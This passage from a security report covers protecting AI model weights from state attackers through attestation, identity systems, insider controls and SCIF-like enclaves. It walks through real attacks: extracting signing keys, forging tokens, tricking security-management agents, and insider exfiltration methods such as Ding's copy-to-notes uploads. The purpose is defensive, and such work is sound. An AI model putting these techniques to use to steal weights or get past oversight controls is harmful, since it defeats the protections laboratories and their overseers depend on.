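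None of this fully protects a laptop that someone tampered with on its way from the factory, or that a researcher left in a hotel room for an evening. The laboratory could move any laptop that has been out of its owner's control to a lower tier until staff inspect it, and could give researchers separate computers for travel.

### Extracting the signing key

An attacker who obtains the attestation key itself can sign false statements on any computer and no longer needs a healthy machine to answer challenges. Recent attacks of this kind have targeted servers. Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor attests to what is running there much as a TPM attests to the start-up sequence.

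TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, extracts Intel's attestation keys by observing encrypted data as it moves to and from memory. The attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn to recognise certain values without decrypting them. The researchers recognised pieces of a secret number that the processor used while signing, which let them calculate the key from one signature. Intel's system still rated the machine as fully up to date. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

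*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attacker also has to take over the server's kernel and that the attack takes three minutes. Two similar attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before. WireTap obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the equipment cost at about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM.

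The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that such physical attacks are outside what the companies' protections cover. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

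Attackers can sometimes defeat attestation without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The owner of such a server could then forge attestations that it is running the newest, safest software.

An attacker can extract one of these keys from a server bought on the open market. If a laboratory's verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can then pose as a trusted machine without going near the laboratory. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only specific processors that the owner knows to be in a secure place, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations formally endorse their own machines. Both measures suit an AI laboratory, which can list its servers as it installs them. The same list would help it check its accelerators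 inside an enclave. A technician, or someone who reaches a listed server before delivery, could still attack it, and guards and inspections are a better defence against that than cryptography.

A laptop with a separate TPM keeps its attestation key inside the chip, so observing the laptop's memory would not reveal the key. An attacker could instead steal the chip and move it into a counterfeit device. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that the verifier may then be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original.

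### What a state attacker can afford

Any attacker above the amateur level on RAND's scale could easily afford $5 or $1,000 of equipment. For a state, the main constraints are expert time, the risk to agents who need physical access, and the chance that discovery will ruin the operation.

Stealing tokens and working through a researcher's laptop are the easiest attacks by these measures. The state can do either from abroad once it has malware on one of 300 laptops. Often it can install the malware by sending a convincing message with a malicious attachment. If it had to buy a browser flaw for $500,000 instead, that would take 5% of an OC4 budget. Device-bound sessions and short token lifetimes make stolen tokens much less useful, so a laboratory that adopts them should expect the attacker to work from the laptop itself, which no current defence reliably detects.

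Faking posture is also affordable for attackers because one flaw in a popular product gives access to many organisations, but attestation and prompt patching make it less useful. Relaying a challenge is easy if the laboratory has not tied quotes to connections, but achieves little otherwise. Attackers can also extract keys at little cost from servers they have bought, but these keys are useful only if the laboratory accepts processors it does not own.

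Physically tampering with a laptop's firmware or TPM requires an agent to get access to the machine, for example while its owner is staying at a hotel. RAND's OC4 operations include physical work of this kind, so a state could target a few selected people, most obviously the 25 who can read the weights. Attacking a server inside the laboratory's data centre is harder and more likely to expose the agent, so a state would probably reserve it for a top-priority operation.

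A laboratory should therefore assume that an attacker already controls some of its tier 3 laptops, and set its rules by what the attacker could do with one. Under rule 5, the attacker cannot use the laptop to copy a checkpoint without a second cleared person's approval, but may find it easiest to get that approval by asking for it in the first researcher's name.

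## When the identity system is compromised or the insider is authorised

An attacker who controls the illustrative laboratory's identity provider may be able to forge the second approval that rule 5 requires. Zero trust makes every other system rely on a few central ones, and an intruder in one of those may be able to impersonate any staff member.

### How one signing key can stand in for every user

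When a researcher logs in, the identity provider creates a token containing her name, her groups, the time and method of her login, and an expiry time. It signs the token with a private key. Other systems hold the matching public key, which lets them check a signature but not make one. They don't check her password or security key themselves, so they accept whatever a correctly signed token contains.

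A thief who copies the private key can therefore forge tokens on any computer, including one falsely recording that a cleared researcher touched her security key a minute ago. She would notice nothing. Changing her password would not stop the thief, and the hardware keys that protected Google's staff from phishing would not either, because the thief never visits a login page.

If the identity provider also issues the laptops' certificates, and colleagues approve requests by clicking a button in a web application that accepts its tokens, an intruder who controls the provider can forge the rest of the evidence for rule 5 too. Rule 5 then appears to make several checks, but they all depend on one system. An intruder in the policy engine can get access even more simply, by adding a more permissive rule above rule 5.

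NIST lists this kind of subversion first among seven threats to zero-trust designs. Administrators who can edit the engine's rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes. The policy administrator, the component that tells gateways to open connections, can admit a device that the rules exclude if it is compromised. To counter these threats, NIST calls for logging and auditing every change. The log is useful only if the administrators it tracks cannot edit it.

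Other threats on the list make the first one easier. An intruder who gets into the tool for writing access rules can see which accounts are worth stealing. In the illustrative laboratory, these belong to 25 people. Stored traffic records can help an intruder map the network. Software agents that manage security settings may log in with a simple API key, where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity. An attacker might steal that key or trick the agent into making a change. In 2020 NIST described how such agents should authenticate as an open issue. An AI laboratory whose agents maintain its infrastructure has more of these agents to secure than most companies.

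NIST also warns of encrypted traffic that monitoring tools cannot read, of outages, and of dependence on one supplier. Without breaking into anything, a saboteur could stop all 300 researchers from working by flooding the policy administrator with traffic. If the identity system's supplier has a serious flaw, moving to another may be slow and extremely expensive.

The remaining threat is a stolen account or a malicious insider. Zero trust should limit either one to what the account could already reach, which NIST counts as an advantage over older networks. Attackers will therefore concentrate on the accounts that can reach what they want.

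### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The hackers broke further into the networks of a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Many organisations at the time ran their own login server. When a user logged in, the server issued a signed statement, called an assertion, which Microsoft's cloud accepted as proof of the login. At some victims, the hackers gained administrator rights on this server and copied its signing key, which let them forge an assertion for any user. Microsoft's cloud then opened that user's email without asking for a password or a second proof of identity, because according to the assertion the login server had already checked both.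 The security company CyberArk had described the technique in 2017 and named it Golden SAML, after the format of the assertions.

The campaign ran for about nine months before FireEye, a security company and itself a victim, uncovered it in December 2020. FireEye had noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. This clue existed because the hackers had used an ordinary account, which leaves more traces than a forged assertion.

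### Microsoft's stolen key

In the SolarWinds campaign, each stolen key gave access to one organisation's accounts. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key that belonged to Microsoft itself. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, described the group as affiliated with China in its 2024 report on the theft. The Board also reported that Google had linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, the intrusion that led Google to build BeyondCorp.

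Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal email. A flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens meant that the key also worked for company and government accounts, which it should not have. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access for at least six weeks.

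Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was replacing such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. As a result, the seven-year-old key still worked in 2023. The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft after noticing suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a detailed log that Microsoft then supplied only to customers who paid extra. A customer without that log would have had little chance of detecting the intrusion.

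### A flaw that opened every customer's directory

Two years later, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate users of Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, without stealing a key. Microsoft's services use undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer's directory they came from. Mollema could request a token in his own test directory and use it to pose as any user in another organisation's directory.

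That included global administrators, who can create accounts and grant them any permission. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema explains that an attacker could also have used such accounts to reach an organisation's Microsoft 365 and Azure services. The Stack reports that the tokens were exempt from conditional access, Microsoft's name for the rules its policy engine applies. Even the strictest rules therefore gave a customer no protection against this attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

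Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report, and nobody appears to have exploited it, according to ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw*. Customers could not easily confirm this because the old interface did not log what callers read, although any changes would have left a record.

A laboratory that used Entra ID to control access to its weights could have done nothing about this flaw until Microsoft fixed it. If the weights had been in an enclave with no connection to Entra ID, an attacker could still have read the laboratory's email and documents, but would have had no path to the weights.

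### An engineer with permission to read the files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors train and run AI models efficiently. His job gave him authorised access to confidential material on the hardware in Google's AI data centres and the software that manages it.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple's Notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this at intervals from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

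The indictment counted more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised the number to more than 1,000 in new charges in February 2025. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

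Google had many of the controls of a zero-trust design. It authenticated every device, required two-factor login, limited sensitive files to staff whose work involved them, and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Its software compared employees' login locations with their badge-scan locations, and it restricted network access for staff travelling in China. Ding spent five months there from October 2022, while the uploads continued. On a later trip, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office to make it look as though he was at work.

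Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the earlier files. After signing it, and less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

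In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

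The access checks probably worked correctly throughout. Ding was a real employee on a managed laptop, reading documents his job allowed him to read. Google failed in how it used its logs, which were detailed enough to reconstruct a year of uploads within days, but nobody identified the theft until there was another reason to search them. Copying the text into notes also separated it from the original files and from any label or access rule attached to them.

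The case is weaker evidence about BeyondCorp as a whole. The indictment does not mention the system or describe Ding trying to open anything he lacked permission to see, so the case does not show whether Google would have refused him. The stolen material was documentation, not model weights, and as plain text its 2,000 pages would pass through a cap of 100 kilobits per second in about eight minutes. A rule blocking uploads to personal accounts would have forced him to find another way.

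Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A laboratory should expect an insider trained by an intelligence service to be more careful than this one, and not to pitch to investors in public.

### The cryptography beneath every check

Tokens, device certificates and attestation quotes are all digitally signed. The signatures can be trusted only while forging one without the private key is practically impossible, which depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve the problem behind a widely used signature method, an attacker could forge tokens without breaking into the identity provider, however well the laboratory guarded its keys.

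AI has recently made this a more practical concern. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

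The companies did not name the affected methods, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the signatures on a laboratory's tokens are at risk. The companies are also withholding their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

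They reported the weaknesses to the US government before the announcement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It also asked them to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace a cryptographic method without rebuilding the system around it.

A laboratory's first job is to list every place where it makes or checks a signature, including command-line tools, agents, build systems and the security chips in laptops. A chip may support only the signature methods its maker built in, so some hardware may need replacing. After adding a new method, the laboratory also has to switch off the old one, because an attacker could still use a forged signature of the old kind on any server that accepts it. Switching it off is difficult if the laboratory has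 forgotten about a server that needs it.

An air gap would still keep outsiders away from the enclave if a signature method failed. But a laboratory whose SL5 network covers several sites would have to update the encrypted links between them as well.

### Protecting the signing keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that protects a server's signing keys much as a TPM protects a laptop's. In December 2020, in response to the SolarWinds campaign, the NSA recommended keeping token-signing keys in such modules. An intruder on the identity provider's server can still use the module to sign false tokens, but only until staff regain control of the server, whereas a copied key works until every system stops accepting it. Staff can also compare the module's count of signatures with the provider's record of logins. Surplus signatures may indicate forgery.

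Replacing keys regularly limits the damage if someone copies one. The Review Board found that Google had automated this where possible after Operation Aurora. Google had also moved many of its systems to tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry in the database, so the service refuses it even if its signature is valid. The check requires a database lookup for each token, and it would not stop intruders who control the identity provider, since they could add the entry themselves.

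### A separate identity provider for the weights

The laboratory can also run one identity provider for email, documents and code, and another for the systems that hold the weights. An intruder who took over the first could read the email, documents and code but could not log in to the checkpoint storage. This works only if the second provider does not accept logins authenticated by the first. In the SolarWinds campaign, the hackers used that kind of trust link between identity systems to move from the victims' own networks into the cloud.

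The second provider should also run on different software. The 2025 flaw in Entra ID crossed the boundaries between customers, so it would have exposed both directories of a laboratory that used Entra for each. Each provider should have its own administrators, working from separate machines, because one stolen laptop could otherwise give access to both.

The arrangement is manageable if few people need it. The illustrative laboratory's 25 cleared researchers would each carry a second security key, and administrators would have to close two accounts whenever a researcher left. Extending it to all 300 researchers and thousands of agents would take much more work, and a forgotten account on the second provider could cancel out the benefit.

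### Requiring a second person

The laboratory should extend rule 5's two-person approval to changes in the access rules, new administrator accounts and replacement signing keys, since an insider who could make any of these changes alone could get around rule 5. Some hardware security modules can enforce this by blocking such an operation until a set number of people have presented their own smart cards. Changes to keys and rules are rare enough for this to be practical, unlike logins.

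If the policy engine checks the approvals, an intruder who controls the engine can skip the check. It is safer for the checkpoint storage itself to verify two signatures made on devices that the main identity provider does not control.

Requiring a second person makes it harder for a state to recruit enough insiders. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of recruiting any given cleared researcher, and each attempt is independent. With 25 cleared people, the chance of recruiting at least one is about 40%, and the chance of recruiting at least two is about 9%. With only 10, the figures fall to 18% and less than 2%. The real chances are unknown, and one recruit may introduce another, so the benefit could be smaller.

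An insider may also not need to recruit the second person. Someone scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China, and a busy colleague might approve a copy with as little thought. The approver needs to know what the copy is for and to be free to refuse without offending anyone.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Two-person approval cannot cover reading, because engineers open documents all day, so the laboratory has to rely on the policy engine to compare each request with the user's history. In one of NIST's examples, an accountant who logs in at midnight from an unfamiliar place may have to provide further proof of identity. The State Department's mailbox alert worked similarly, and it caught an intrusion in which every token carried a valid signature.

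False alarms limit how sensitive such monitoring can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of the illustrative laboratory's 300 researchers each working day, staff have about 750 innocent cases to investigate a year. Raising the threshold reduces the workload but lets a patient thief take more without being flagged. Ding's roughly 1,000 files average about three a day over the year, and an engineer might easily open more than that in a morning.

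Monitoring where data goes is more promising than counting the documents people read. Researchers seldom have a good reason to send files from research laptops to a personal cloud account, so the laboratory can block such uploads and investigate attempts to get around the block. It can also limit access to its most valuable documents by project, so that an engineer who steals documents has had access to only one project's methods.

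## Identity checks inside an isolated network

Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on networks that nobody can reach from the internet. Insiders have still stolen files from these networks, partly because people who could log in often had access to far more than their jobs required. A laboratory that isolates its model weights but doesn't check users inside the network would have the same weakness.

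### Three thefts from classified networks

In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied hacking tools from DevLAN, a closed network where the agency's cyber unit developed its software. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history and estimates it at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper estimate is 34 times the size of the illustrative laboratory's model.

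Users of DevLAN shared administrator passwords, so the logs could not show who had used an administrator account. The network had no effective controls on removable media. Most of the sensitive tools were open to users who did not work on them, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The CIA did not monitor what users did, which is why its estimate is so wide. It learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later, and the task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a state instead, the agency might still not have known. DevLAN had passed its certification and met every CIA requirement of the time.

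The CIA judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the network's "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones. This is some evidence that size and internal barriers help protect data, although the CIA lacked proper logs and was inferring that the folder had not been taken.

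The agency already had a warning. SecurityWeek notes that the theft came almost three years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took classified files from the NSA. As a system administrator, he could copy files to removable media without a second person. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had still not done enough to reduce the number of people with administrator rights or authority to move data off its networks.

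Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer technician, had a personal login and a valid clearance. He maintained systems connected to JWICS, the top-secret intelligence network, and the same access let him read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many staff treated a clearance and a login as permission to read anything they could find. Nothing checked whether he needed each document for his work, and nothing controlled print jobs. On night shifts he was one of three people in the building, sometimes alone for hours, and could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing.

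The FBI believes he began posting secrets on the chat service Discord as early as February 2022, 14 months before his arrest. Colleagues noticed him reading or discussing intelligence up to four times, and supervisors ordered him to stop. Three people who knew they had to report him to security officials deliberately held back the full details. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

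An AI laboratory has many people in Teixeira's position. For example, an engineer who moves checkpoints between storage systems needs control of the disks but doesn't need to read the weights. If the laboratory encrypts the checkpoints and gives the key only to the machines that run the model, the engineer can still move the checkpoints but can't use the weights.

### A login that never leaves the building

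Many companies use a cloud identity provider, which an isolated network cannot reach, so the laboratory has to run its own. The US Department of Defense (DoD) allows for this in the list of zero-trust activities it gives its components. A component can set up a local source of identity records and manage it by hand at first, as long as it tracks people who join, move or leave and clearly identifies everyone with administrator rights.

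The laboratory also needs its own certificate authority, a server that signs certificates for staff and machines. Whoever holds the authority's main key can create a valid identity for anyone, so staff keep that key offline in a safe and use it only to authorise a second key for everyday signing.

Each researcher carries a smart card whose chip holds a private key. To log in, she inserts the card at a terminal and types a PIN. The identity provider sends the card a random number, and the card signs it. The provider then checks four things:

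- The signature matches the public key in her certificate.
- The laboratory's own authority issued the certificate.
- The certificate has not expired.
- Its serial number is not on the revocation list, a signed list of certificates that the laboratory has cancelled.

If all four checks pass, the provider issues a session token. In Kerberos, a login system common on internal networks, the token is called a ticket and lasts ten hours by default in Microsoft's version. The terminal also has a certificate, and the network switch can keep the terminal's port closed until that certificate is verified, which, like the earlier steps, works without the internet.

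### How long a cancelled card still works

An identity system normally gets recent information over the internet, such as who has resigned and which software has a new flaw. On an isolated network this information arrives late, so the policy engine makes decisions using outdated facts in the meantime.

A cancelled card can stay useful for up to

P + D + L

where P is the time between revocation lists, D is the time it takes to deliver one, and L is the lifetime of a session. In the worst case, staff cancel the card just after one list goes out, and its holder logs in just before the next one arrives. The table gives examples with assumed delays.

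| Out-of-date item | Assumed delays | Longest time it stays accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled card, with hourly lists sent over the internal network | 1 hour, plus a 10-hour session | 11 hours |
| Cancelled card, with weekly lists carried in on disc | 7 days, plus 1 day of screening and a 10-hour session | 8 days and 10 hours |
| Terminal without a new security patch | Up to 30 days to the next monthly transfer, plus 5 days of testing and 7 days allowed for installation | 42 days |

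The first row shows why the certificate authority should be inside the isolated network, where it can send out new lists itself. Someone still has to notify it when a researcher resigns. Google's user groups change automatically with its personnel records, but an isolated laboratory's personnel system is probably on the ordinary office network. The laboratory could send a daily list of leavers in through a data diode, or have a manager report each departure to the enclave's administrators. The laboratory can also end a dismissed researcher's open sessions at once, which removes L from the sum.

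These figures assume that every machine installs a new list as soon as it arrives. Some software keeps using the old list until it expires, so each list should expire soon after the next is due. If a delivery fails and the list expires, the laboratory must either lock everyone out or accept cards it cannot check. It could then reasonably refuse all access to the weights but let people continue to read code.

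The unpatched terminal is harder to deal with because the policy engine treats it as fully up to date until the monthly transfer brings in the new patch and the matching posture rule. A recruited employee or imported malware could exploit the flaw for all 42 days. The laboratory needs a faster route for urgent patches. Attestation has a similar problem because chip makers publish new reference values and lists of cancelled keys online, and staff have to bring copies into the network.

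Every expiry date also depends on a correct clock. An attacker who sets a server's clock back a year can make it accept an expired certificate. Clock errors can also cause failures without an attacker, because Kerberos by default rejects requests from a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 1.7 seconds a day, or five minutes in about six months. The laboratory cannot use internet time servers, but it can install an atomic clock or a satellite receiver. An atomic clock drifts by less than a second a year, while a satellite receiver depends on a signal that a nearby attacker could fake. With three independent clocks, machines can ignore one that disagrees with the other two.

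Finally, if the identity provider fails, its own administrators cannot log in to repair it. Organisations therefore keep emergency accounts with long passwords that work without the provider. These accounts bypass most of the checks, so the laboratory should seal the two halves of each password in separate safes, sound an alarm whenever anyone uses an account, and change its password afterwards. If administrators start using these accounts for routine work, the laboratory will have the same problem with shared passwords that DevLAN had.

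### Zero trust on the Pentagon's Secret network

The US Defense Department is trying to add zero-trust checks to isolated networks on a far larger scale. SIPRNet, its network for information classified up to Secret, connects military units around the world and is separate from the public internet.

The department's 2022 plan for IT systems has 152 activities. SC Media reports that 91 of them make up the "target" level, due by fiscal 2027 (which ends on 30 September 2027), and 61 the "advanced" level, due by fiscal 2032. Slides from DoW CIO (2025), the office of the chief information officer at what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, apply both deadlines to unclassified and Secret systems. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 152 activities into five phases. The first is Discovery, and the next two complete the target level. The guidelines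 are also for military contractors and other operators of national security systems, so an AI laboratory with defence contracts may need to know them.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs SIPRNet, builds many of the tools through a programme called Thunderdome. DISA's *Thunderdome* lists the programme's main parts as central identity management, cloud-based gateways that check users before connecting them, and networks that administrators can divide in software. DISA began with the unclassified network. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it extended the prototype contract by six months to develop a separate version for SIPRNet, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DISA Extends Thunderdome Zero Trust Prototype for Classified Network*. HSToday described SIPRNet's existing framework as antiquated.

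GovCIO Media & Research's *DISA, Navy Progress in Zero Trust Implementation Goals* reports that Thunderdome later passed 152 zero-trust exercises in testing. The plan has the same number of activities, so the test probably checked that each required function was present and worked. Passing is weak evidence that a skilled intruder could not get around those functions, and the article does not identify the network that DISA tested.

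Progress across the rest of the department was slow. In February 2025, its 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). Civilian agencies have struggled even with planning. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, found that only 5 of 22 had addressed all the planning guidance it examined. Officials at the others cited reasons including shortages of staff and money.

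Less than a year before its September 2027 zero-trust deadline, the department is still looking for a new identity system. In November 2026, DISA asked companies to build a prototype for both the unclassified network and SIPRNet. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that the current system's directories are fragmented and that the service that lets users work across the armed forces causes "severe latency". Its old authorisation methods also cannot reassess a user's attributes as circumstances change, which is one of the main purposes of a policy engine. DISA must provide an identity service up to the Secret level by the same month as the zero-trust deadline, which leaves almost no time to connect other systems to it.

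DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, gave an example of how the checks should work on SIPRNet. A commander in the field may accept risky data within his own part of the network, but any data leaving that part for the rest of SIPRNet must pass through a security device. This resembles the boundary between the SL5 Network and a Weight Enclave. Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that Stanton also warned that giving such a complex system to a command without trained operators would fail.

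Reports of a data breach at Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, emerged in December 2026. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, experts told Bernstein (2026) that zero trust keeps changing and is never finished.

A laboratory has an easier task than the Pentagon because it can start with new equipment, one directory and 300 researchers, and does not have to connect the systems of 58 organisations. The Pentagon's experience still suggests setting up the identity system first and hiring people who can run it, because every later check depends on both.

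### People, code and accelerators under the SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard* does not treat people as trusted merely because they are on its isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues place every job at the laboratory in one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close it brings a person to the model weights and the systems that guard them.

| Level | What the laboratory requires |
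|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background disclosure form, a standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person rules |
| SenL-5, for weight custodians | Also special handling rules, restrictions after leaving the job, and intensive monitoring on the most sensitive systems; new screening every 13 months |

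The disclosure form is modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against records it may lawfully see. It cannot ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. They also ask whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which restrict it, and how to screen foreign staff to the same standard. The US government may help with the vetting problem. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon and other agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and it mentions help with vetting staff.

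Any operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. Suppose five of the illustrative laboratory's 25 cleared researchers are custodians, and a state has an independent 2% chance of recruiting each of the 25. The state has about a 9% chance of recruiting the two people it would need under an ordinary two-person rule, and requiring a custodian lowers that to about 3.5%. The laboratory can enforce the rule cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone.

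The standard bans interactive coding in a Weight Enclave and requires even the small programs that perform individual calculations on an accelerator to be tested and signed. An attacker who controls the host, the ordinary server that directs the accelerators, might still leak data by running several signed programs in an unusual order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or that the laboratory could merge the programs into larger ones and check each as a whole. They are not sure that either method is feasible for everyday work such as training and interpretability.

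The accelerators also have to prove their identity to each other before exchanging data. Each does this with a key built in at manufacture, without relying on the host. Data reaches an accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. An intruder with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. The links between accelerators are also encrypted.

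Laboratories cannot yet buy accelerators that do all this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from processors of that kind. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not depend on the main processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to ask for them now. The team behind the standard is building mock SL5 data centres with some leading laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme.

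### Copying one checkpoint

Suppose the illustrative laboratory has adopted all these controls and has the accelerators it needs. One of its 25 cleared researchers wants to study a checkpoint and must copy it from training storage to the interpretability machines in the same Weight Enclave.

1. At a terminal on the outer network, she inserts her smart card and types her PIN. The identity provider checks her card against the revocation list, and the policy engine checks the terminal's attestation, her sensitivity level and her project.
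2. She fills in a request that names the checkpoint, the destination and the reason. She has no command line inside the enclave, so she cannot start the copy herself.
3. She reads the details on a separate device and signs them. A custodian reads them on another device, asks her about anything unclear, and signs too.
4. The storage system in the enclave verifies both signatures itself and starts the copying program, which the laboratory has already tested and signed.
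5. The program asks the destination accelerators for attestations and compares them with the laboratory's list of its own chips.
6. The storage system sends the checkpoint in encrypted form, and only those accelerators can decrypt it.
7. The enclave records the copy and sends a one-line confirmation to the outer network.

A custodian who had just been dismissed could still approve a copy until the storage system received the new revocation list, so the laboratory should have that system check for a new list before every copy.

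If the interpretability machines were at another site, the egress cap would make sending the checkpoint over the network far too slow, so staff would have to carry it there on an encrypted drive and transport the key separately.

An attacker's best target may be the signature on the copying program. If one person could sign code without a second signer, that person could approve a version that makes the requested copy and also writes the weights to a spare drive. The researcher and the custodian would see an ordinary request and approve it. The laboratory must therefore also require two people to sign code, at least one of whom must read it closely enough to notice the extra copy.

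## Whether the most valuable weights need SCIF-like facilities

Every check in the checkpoint example assumes that nobody can open the server and tamper with it. American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files in SCIFs, rooms or buildings built to strict federal rules, partly to prevent that kind of access. An AI lab could keep its weights in a similar facility, although the rules suit offices with safes better than halls full of accelerators.

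### What each part of the building is for

Intelligence Community Directive 705, in force since 2010, sets the rules for SCIFs, and separate technical standards give the details. Thiergart and colleagues' *SL5 Standard* adapts a subset of these. It requires a "Red Zone" wherever a machine can reach protected information over the network, so laboratory offices with such terminals need the same construction as the data centre.

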